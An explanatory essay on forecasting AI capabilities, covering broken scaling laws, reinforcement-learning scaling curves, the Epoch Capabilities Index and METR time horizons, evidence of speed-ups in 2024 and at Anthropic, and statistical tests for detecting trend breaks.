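Some scaling curves follow one power law up to a certain size and a different one after it. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves. With a single bend, it is:

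y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is the model's error, x is its size, data or compute, and a is the error floor. The curve bends at x = d, and f describes how gradual the bend is. Well below the bend, x/d is a small fraction, and raising it to the power 1/f makes it even smaller if the bend is sharp. The last factor is then almost exactly 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above the bend, the last factor is close to (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁.

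The table shows how far the error lies below the old power law when c₁ is 0.5. It measures the error above the floor, for a sharp bend (f = 0.1) and a gradual one (f = 1):

| Scale, compared with the bend | Gap with a sharp bend | Gap with a gradual bend |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | less than a billionth of 1% | 4.7% |
| Half | 0.005% | 18% |
| At the bend | 3.4% | 29% |
| Twice | 29% | 42% |
| Ten times | 68% | 70% |

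With the sharp bend, a forecaster with data only up to half the critical scale would have to detect a difference of 0.005%, which ordinary variation between training runs would normally hide. A gradual bend leaves early signs, but the forecaster may mistake them for a slightly different power law.

Caballero and colleagues tested how far a scaling-law fit can extrapolate by training a small model to add four-digit numbers. The scaling curve bent at about 415 training examples, and they could predict the rest of it only if their data included runs with 720 examples or more. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they could average an unlimited number of runs. They still needed runs with at least 415 examples, so removing the noise let them predict the rest of the curve sooner, but not before the bend.

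Caballero and colleagues' formula gave the best extrapolations on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks in a comparison with four simpler formulas. But in nearly all these tests, the fitted data already included the area around a bend in the curve, so the formula is good at describing a bend that has begun to appear. Caballero and colleagues write that no method can extrapolate past an additional sharp bend that lies far enough beyond the data.

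### From loss to ability

People who use AI models care about what the models can do, which does not improve in a fixed way as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or jumped after a long flat stretch.

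The share could be quite different for other tasks and models. When Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used in two research projects, some fell into different categories in the two projects. A test of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one project and a clean one in the other, where details such as the number of answer choices differed. A test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one project because that project's models were too similar in loss. Some tasks in the unpredictable 61% may therefore have a regular curve that the experiments did not reveal.

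Researchers also disagree about whether sudden gains are real or come from how tasks are scored. Suppose an answer has ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are correct. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves 0.7^10, or 2.8%, of the problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Accuracy per step can therefore improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a different measure can remove some apparent jumps. Lourie and colleagues accept this but cite later work in which other jumps remained "stubbornly emergent".

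A gradual measure helps with forecasting, but a jump in the all-or-nothing score still matters. An attacker who needs ten steps in a row to work gains little from a model that usually fails on at least one of them, but a great deal from a model that seldom fails. A forecaster concerned about harm should therefore predict the success rate per step and convert it into the chance of completing the whole task.

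Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30%. It gets the question right if the three wrong answers have 25%, 25% and 20%, but gets it wrong if one of them has 40%. Forecasting the probability of the correct answer is therefore not enough to predict the score.

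OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the decline, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have got the direction wrong.

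More recent methods predict task scores better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the past progress of publicly available models to forecast their accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. A low average error can still include a large miss on one task, and a method that learns from past curves may fail if a new kind of training produces a different curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that task accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the training conditions. The disagreement with Lourie and colleagues is therefore partly about how much of the training process stays the same.

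### The training recipe

A scaling law describes one type of model, trained on one kind of data by one method. If developers change any of these, they may need new constants or a different formula. For diffusion language models, which fill in a text by repeatedly refining it, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports exponents similar to Chinchilla's but recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data for the same compute. Even when the model type, data and method stay the same, the best ratio of data to parameters depends on the goal. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the usual advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often use far more data than that, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

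Reinforcement learning was a larger change. After pretraining, the model attempts problems and receives rewards for correct answers. Developers also began to let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI increased the compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

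The Chinchilla formula has no term for reinforcement learning or for the length of the model's reasoning at run time. If two developers pretrain identical models and one then adds a large amount of reinforcement learning, the formula gives the same pretraining loss for both. That figure can be exactly right, but it doesn't explain why one model solves far more problems. The pretraining law could therefore have held throughout the faster progress that came with reasoning models.

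Pretraining loss remains useful as one of several inputs to a forecast. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that it strongly predicts how well a model performs after a given amount of reinforcement learning. In their fitted formula, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute then adds a fixed amount to performance. A forecast using both should do better than one based on pretraining loss alone, but only once researchers know that reinforcement-learning compute matters and have data on it.

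### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues proposed an S-shaped curve for the share of problems that a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling this share approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B measures how steep the curve is.

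A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of a training run correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the results up to 45,000. These predictions extended two to three times beyond the fitted data and were tested on new mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems. Both runs used recipes that had proved stable. Some other designs became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, and a smooth curve fitted before that point would not have predicted the instability.

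Small changes in the training recipe could also move the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with greater numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% of problems to 61%, while repeated runs of their final recipe varied by only about two points. Before that change, a forecaster who fitted the curve perfectly would still have put the limit about nine points too low.

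A different formula may fit equally well. Some researchers, including Meta in its description of the Muse Spark model, report performance that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Suppose the S-shaped curve starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10. A straight line can then match it exactly at three points:

| Compute | S-shaped curve | Straight line in the logarithm of compute |
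|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 40 | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 80 | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| 160 | 57.6% | 66.7% |

If the data end at 20, a perfect fit at all three points does not help choose between the formulas. At twice that compute, they differ by 1.3 percentage points, which noise could easily hide. At eight times, they differ by 9 points, and the straight line has passed the ceiling.

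Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found the same problem in real training runs. Both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation on average over the first 200 training steps. The researchers then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The straight line was closer for a model trained on mathematics alone, while the S-shaped curve was generally closer for one trained on mathematics and programming, where progress had begun to level off. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range, so both should fit well there.

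The predictions were reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute but less reliable for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had mostly tested their model on problems like those in its training, so this test is harder and more relevant to forecasting general ability.

The best model size and training settings for reinforcement learning may be easier to predict than its results. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that both follow power laws in compute. It also notes that there are few earlier studies, and that in one of them rewards at larger scales were hard to predict because they did not change smoothly.

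### How far to trust a good fit

A close fit justifies predicting results for models within the range of sizes and data ratios already tried, and extrapolating modestly beyond it with the same training recipe. How far depends on the quantity being predicted. For pretraining loss, OpenAI extrapolated successfully over a factor of 10,000, but the Chinchilla formula lost accuracy within a factor of 50 in Li and Maddison's test. For reinforcement learning, the published successes cover a factor of two or three. Extrapolating task scores requires evidence that scores on that particular task have followed a regular curve.

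Holding out the largest runs as a test shows the likely error better than the quality of the fit does. If a law fitted to small runs predicts runs with 100 times as much compute, we have some reason to trust it over another factor of 100. The test can't rule out a sharp bend beyond the largest run. The small models would have given practically the same results with or without such a bend, so the good fit doesn't change the odds of one.

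Outsiders often don't know how a company trained its model. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data, compute or training method. Someone who extends a public trend to a company's next model therefore has to guess whether the company still trains its models the same way, and the company may be the only one that knows if it has changed its method.

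## Have trends in AI capabilities already broken?

AI progress sped up in 2024, and three of the four measures Epoch AI tested show this clearly. Progress at Anthropic probably sped up again from late 2025, but researchers disagree about the cause. Most of the evidence comes from two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

### How the two measures work

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Ho and colleagues got around this by estimating an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, from 1,324 scores:

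score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an estimated ability of 1.81, would score 6%, o3 (2.51) would score 51% and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 65%. A computer searches for the abilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) that best fit all the real scores at once. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

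The ECI uses the same approach on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the original scale is about 24 points. A single number hides some differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The scores also change slightly whenever Epoch AI re-estimates them. In one version of its table, GPT-5.2 was two points below Gemini 3 Pro, and in a later version it was slightly above. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistical method to better estimate this uncertainty, according to its *Our latest work*.

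METR's time horizon starts from how long tasks take people. For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

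The weak point is the small number of long tasks. METR's revised set has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the time for the other 26. If those estimates are too high, the time horizons of the newest models are too high as well, and steady progress could look like a speed-up.

Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale predicts the time horizon fairly well:

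time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A straight line on the ability scale therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon. By this formula, the time horizon doubled every 6.4 months before April 2024 and every 3.3 months afterward.

### The break of 2024

Those two figures come from the slopes that Ho and colleagues estimated, 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after. Epoch AI estimated that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated, but in October 2024 and by an estimated 40%, compared with 90% for the ECI. If the formula linking the two measures held exactly, both accelerations would be the same size. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much.

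The old pace is less certain than the new one because Epoch AI's data begin only in December 2021 and are very uncertain before 2023. Even so, the change in pace was large enough to make a forecast badly wrong. The best ECI score in April 2024 was 127.6, for GPT-4 Turbo. Someone who added 8 points a year would have expected about 138 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The trend line that Ho and colleagues fitted to data up to September 2024 fell only slightly short, probably in part because those data already included some months of faster progress.

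The date of the break may be an artefact of the method. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. But the method joined two straight lines end to end, so it could not represent a sudden jump. In September 2024 the best reasoning model scored about 4 points more than the best other model. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models then gained 14 points a year, while other models had been gaining 6. If we extend both lines backwards from September, the gap shrinks by 8 points a year, so they meet half a year earlier, in March 2024. A method that allows no jump would therefore find a break in the spring even if nothing had changed until September.

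METR's doubling times show the same acceleration, but they depend heavily on which models METR includes. Its original paper of March 2025 reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019. After METR revised the tasks, the doubling times were:

| Models included | Old tasks | Revised tasks | Growth in a year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
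| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The revision shortened the two recent doubling times by about a fifth. It cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The doubling time for the whole period did not change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. The choice of starting year has a larger effect. On the revised tasks, the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019. This is consistent with a speed-up, but the later periods also contain fewer models.

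### A comparison of eight curves

Faster progress might mean that the trend has shifted to a steeper line, or that it is curving upwards continuously with no break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures. The candidates were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and five curves that rise ever more steeply. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

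Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, using a method called expanding-window validation:

1. Fit each curve to the earliest part of the data, for example ECI scores up to June 2024.
2. Use it to predict later scores, and record the typical error over the next six months.
3. Add the next observation, fit the curve again, and repeat until the data run out.

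As with scaling laws, this is a better test than how closely a trend fits past data. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways and checked whether leaving out a few observations changed the ranking.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a set of programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

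All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a general speedup. Computers can check answers in these fields, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

The comparison also could not settle whether the best models will keep improving at the new pace until something else changes, as the pair of lines implies, or whether progress will keep getting faster, as the upward curves imply. Several of the curves predicted individual measures almost as well as the pair of lines did. Nobody could have used the pair of lines to predict the break, because before September 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

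### A forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that it was steepest on 6 June 2025, so by their account growth had already begun to level off.

An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling when it is steepest. On METR's old tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 minutes in August. Doubling these figures gives an implied ceiling of roughly three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, four days before the date on the paper, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. METR used its revised tasks for that estimate, and these give somewhat higher figures for recent models, but the change in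 tasks is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The S-curve had looked good partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. They minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR had fitted its exponential curve to the logarithm of the time horizon. By their measure, a 10% error on a model with a 173-minute horizon counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% error on GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes. The S-curve's much smaller error therefore mostly shows that it passed close to the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

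Ge and colleagues also offered a second model, in which a time horizon is the product of a model's basic ability and its reasoning ability. Each follows its own S-curve, steepest in November 2024 for basic ability and in June 2026 for reasoning. Progress can then look exponential for years because a new technology takes off as the previous one flattens, but that pattern ends when no new technology arrives. They say that extending METR's trend amounts to predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming.

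That is a good reason to distrust a long extrapolation, but the simplified model in their proof fits the record poorly. An S-curve's percentage growth is fastest at its start, so multiplying several S-curves together produces a curve whose percentage growth can only slow down. METR's doubling times became shorter instead. The model they fitted to the data avoids this problem because its reasoning term starts only when reasoning models appear.

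There was no plateau by November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that MIT Technology Review wrote that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's update that month. Ge and colleagues had said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their paper shows how easy it is to find a plateau in a short series, but it does not show that a plateau is impossible.

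### A forecast that was too cautious

Ajeya Cotra made the opposite mistake in January 2026, when she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. She extrapolated the trend since 2019, which gave slightly less than 20 hours, and added a few hours because the recent trend might be faster.

The table of doubling times shows how much depended on that adjustment. A year's growth from January's best time horizon of five hours gives about 18 hours at the pace since 2019, 35 hours at the pace since 2023 and 86 hours at the pace since 2024. Cotra's 60% band ended at 40 hours, so the outcome would be far above it if the most recent pace continued. The forecast could therefore fail without any new break in 2026, because it gave too much weight to years before the most recent one.

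The rise to about 12 hours that led Cotra to call the forecast too conservative took only two and a half months, a doubling every two months. Extending this pace would also be a mistake, because it rests on two models and the second measurement was very uncertain. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The task set had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the new model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

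Using only the most recent data would also be risky, because a few lucky results can look like a trend. Cotra's adjustment was a compromise. She could have allowed for the faster pace by widening her upper range as well as raising her median.

### Scores near zero

When every model fails a benchmark, its scores show no trend to extend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that models must work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

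The formula behind the ability scale shows how a score can do this while ability rises steadily. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 4, and suppose that the best models gain 0.5 units every nine months, about the pace since 2024:

| Months | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.03% |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| 18 | 2.5 | 1.8% |
| 27 | 3.0 | 12% |
| 36 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 45 | 4.0 | 88% |

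For the first 18 months, a forecaster watching only this benchmark would see almost no progress. With a hundred puzzles, scores of 0.03% and 0.2% would usually both appear as zero. A much harder benchmark would give zero too, so the forecaster couldn't tell whether models would solve half the puzzles in a little over two years or in ten. The same problem affects the formula, which Ho and colleagues think probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly all the scores on them are close to zero.

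ARC-AGI-3 scores rose faster than in this example. The puzzles may be so similar in difficulty that a model able to solve some can soon solve most. Developers may have trained their models for this kind of puzzle, or general progress may have sped up. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. GPT-6.2 Astra's two results differ by 30 points, which shows how much a score can depend on the test setup. The low score in March was therefore poor evidence that such abilities were far away, and the high score in November is poor evidence of a structural break.

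### Did progress at Anthropic speed up again?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the main evidence for a second break. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

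The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR changed its methods of analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than those of other companies. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation.

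METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

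### One speed-up for each company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation. He or she points out that the 2024 break was mainly a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. If each company had one speed-up, Anthropic's may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI got a year earlier. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they were not yet good enough.

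Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. The table shows how many ECI points a year each company's best models gained between selected releases:

| Company | 2023 to mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to late summer 2025 | From then to spring or early summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.2 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) | 17.2 (GPT-4o to GPT-5) | 16.5 (GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 11.1 (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 13.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 22.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5) |

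The pattern fits nostalgebraist's description. OpenAI's rate jumped in the middle period and then stayed about the same, while Anthropic's changed little until the last period. But each rate depends on only two scores, and most of the scores are uncertain by several points. If GPT-4's true score was at the low end of its range, OpenAI's rate for the first period would be about 7 instead of 2.2. If we end Anthropic's last period with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Claude Fable 5, its rate for that period falls from 22.4 to 16.4.

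The pattern may also explain METR's lower figure for all developers. If the leading models were already improving faster in 2024, METR's comparison period, which began in March 2024, would include much of that progress. The later increase would then look smaller for the industry than for Anthropic.

But similar timing doesn't prove a similar cause. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its own speed-up. For nostalgebraist to be right, the change must have come from using much more reinforcement learning rather than from introducing it. METR's finding about training compute doesn't by itself rule this out, because a company can shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without using more in total. However, METR also saw figures for training compute in each area, so it could notice such a shift more easily than outsiders could.

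### A jump or a steeper slope

Part of Anthropic's progress may have come from one unusually good model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains the company could identify to "human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but kept the details confidential. If much of the speed-up was a single jump, it is weaker evidence of the future pace.

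dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart of AECI scores to test this. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted the data well. Suppose that the old pace was about 15 points a year and that Anthropic gained 29 points in the year to October 2026. Three explanations of that gain lead to different forecasts:

| Explanation | Gain by October 2026 | Gain by October 2027 |
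|---|---|---|
| No jump, slope 1.9 times as steep | 29 points | 58 points |
| Jump of 4 points, slope 1.63 times as steep | 29 points | 54 points |
| Jump of 14 points, slope unchanged | 29 points | 44 points |

The first two explanations give forecasts that differ by only 4 points after another year, which would be hard to see in such noisy data. The third gives a much slower forecast, but METR's evidence counts against it. According to Mowshowitz, a single step at Mythos could explain the public models but not Anthropic's unreleased ones. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who relied on public releases therefore had a weaker case for a break than people inside the company.

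dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and had only recently doubled. Other possible causes on dprkay's list include hiring, which two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR mentioned, and simple noise.

### How much help would AI have to give?

If AI is responsible for most of a doubling, it must have made researchers very much more productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

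1. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
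3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to sustain the pace. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that its internal models made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to her figure. But people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. The calculation also assumes that METR's doubling is real and mostly due to AI, so it can't serve as evidence for the doubling.

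In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. From this increase, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

METR's explanation requires gains well above the minimum from Kwa's calculation. Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling labour makes the discovery of methods about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). Her range of 2.5 to 3 implies that better methods account for half to two-thirds of progress, so overall progress would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar speedup, 1.15 to 1.3 times, for 2026. The larger gains that METR's explanation requires would probably include help with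 choosing and interpreting experiments as well as writing code.

The public evidence for AI's abilities is weakest for useful research. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how AI performs in their work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The time horizon for real work at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. The gap is not surprising, since the kinds of task differ, but the slower growth is more important because it suggests that a break in benchmark scores need not bring an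 equal break in useful research.

### Google DeepMind's experience

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had seen no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

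In late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements don't necessarily conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, a company could need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing progress that came after the October report. A chief executive's interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but the index was Google DeepMind's own, and outsiders can't check either account.

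Google's experience counts against the idea that using AI heavily to write code is enough to double the pace of progress. It is less informative about Anthropic, whose researchers may have had better models or used them differently.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

More data on Anthropic's total score will help only slowly, since both explanations predict continued fast progress for now. Other kinds of data would be more useful:

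| Evidence | If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up | If AI's help with research caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at OpenAI from late 2025 | No second speed-up | A second speed-up as its researchers rely more on AI |
| Efficiency of pretraining at Anthropic | Improves at about the old rate | Improves faster as well |
| Anthropic's pace over the next two years | Stays level, or falls once reinforcement learning uses most of the training compute | Keeps rising, unless bottlenecks offset better AI |
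| Amount of reinforcement learning | Rises sharply just before the speed-up | Need not change sharply |

OpenAI's public scores show no clear second speed-up by mid-2026, which favours nostalgebraist's view. But METR thinks AI's contribution became large only after the acceleration began, so an effect at OpenAI may not yet have appeared in those scores. AI companies hold the best evidence on pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR saw much of this evidence at Anthropic and concluded that AI was probably the main cause of the acceleration, but it could not publish separate figures for each stage of training.

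An experiment could test AI's contribution more directly. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest models or with models from a year earlier, then compare how much each team improved training for the same computing budget. This would miss some effects, such as ideas passing between teams, but it would measure how much the newer models helped without relying on a trend that several causes could have changed at once.

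## How quickly can a break in a trend be detected?

In simulations, a doubling of the pace of AI progress shows up within two to three months, but the real speed-up of 2024 took more than a year to establish. A change in slope can't be seen on the day it happens because the new trend starts where the old one ended. Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year on the ECI and the pace then doubles. The best score will be only 1.25 points above the old trend after one month, 3.75 after three months and 7.5 after six. Most scores are uncertain by several points, so for the first few months a faster trend looks much like a single release that scored well by chance.

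Rival forecasts can be just as hard to tell apart. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published a two-part model that projected an eventual plateau. Its projections stayed close to METR's exponential trend until early July, so for five months new data could hardly show which forecast was more accurate.

Anyone watching a trend has to decide how much evidence to wait for before concluding that it has broken. Waiting for more evidence avoids many of the false alarms that come from reacting to the first surprising score, but it also delays detection of a real break. Better statistical methods can improve this trade-off, but only more or cleaner data can make detection both quick and reliable.

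### The Chow test and the search for a date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for a break at a known date. It compares one straight line through all the data with two separate lines, one for the data before the date and one for the data after it:

F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of observations. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have four adjustable numbers instead of two. F is the ratio of the improvement per extra number to the noise that remains. If there is no break, F should be around 1.

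The test assumes the date comes from outside the data, such as the day a law took effect. People usually look at the chart first and then test the date where the trend seems to bend, a mistake Bruce Hansen warned about in business cycle research. A scan avoids this by calculating F for every possible date and taking the largest value, known as sup-F. The largest of many values will often be high by chance, so the threshold must be higher. In a long series, F has to exceed about 3.0 to be significant at the 5% level if the date was fixed in advance, and about 5.9 if it came from a scan.

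For a short series, researchers can work out the threshold by simulation:

1. Fit a single line to the data and record the errors around it.
2. Create thousands of artificial series without a break by adding randomly drawn errors to the line.
3. Run the whole scan on each artificial series and record its sup-F.
4. Count how often an artificial sup-F is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

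Another safeguard is to test dates on which nothing special happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), which models how the public responds to new developments in AI, tested for a break in each month of 2022. Four of the months contained a milestone, such as the launch of ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos. The strongest break was in February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked eleventh out of twelve. Testing only the four milestone months would not have shown that the method finds equally strong "breaks" in ordinary months.

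### A break among seventeen models

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI models' skill at planning research. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding model does the programming. The compute multiplier is the computing time that the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed, so a multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3.

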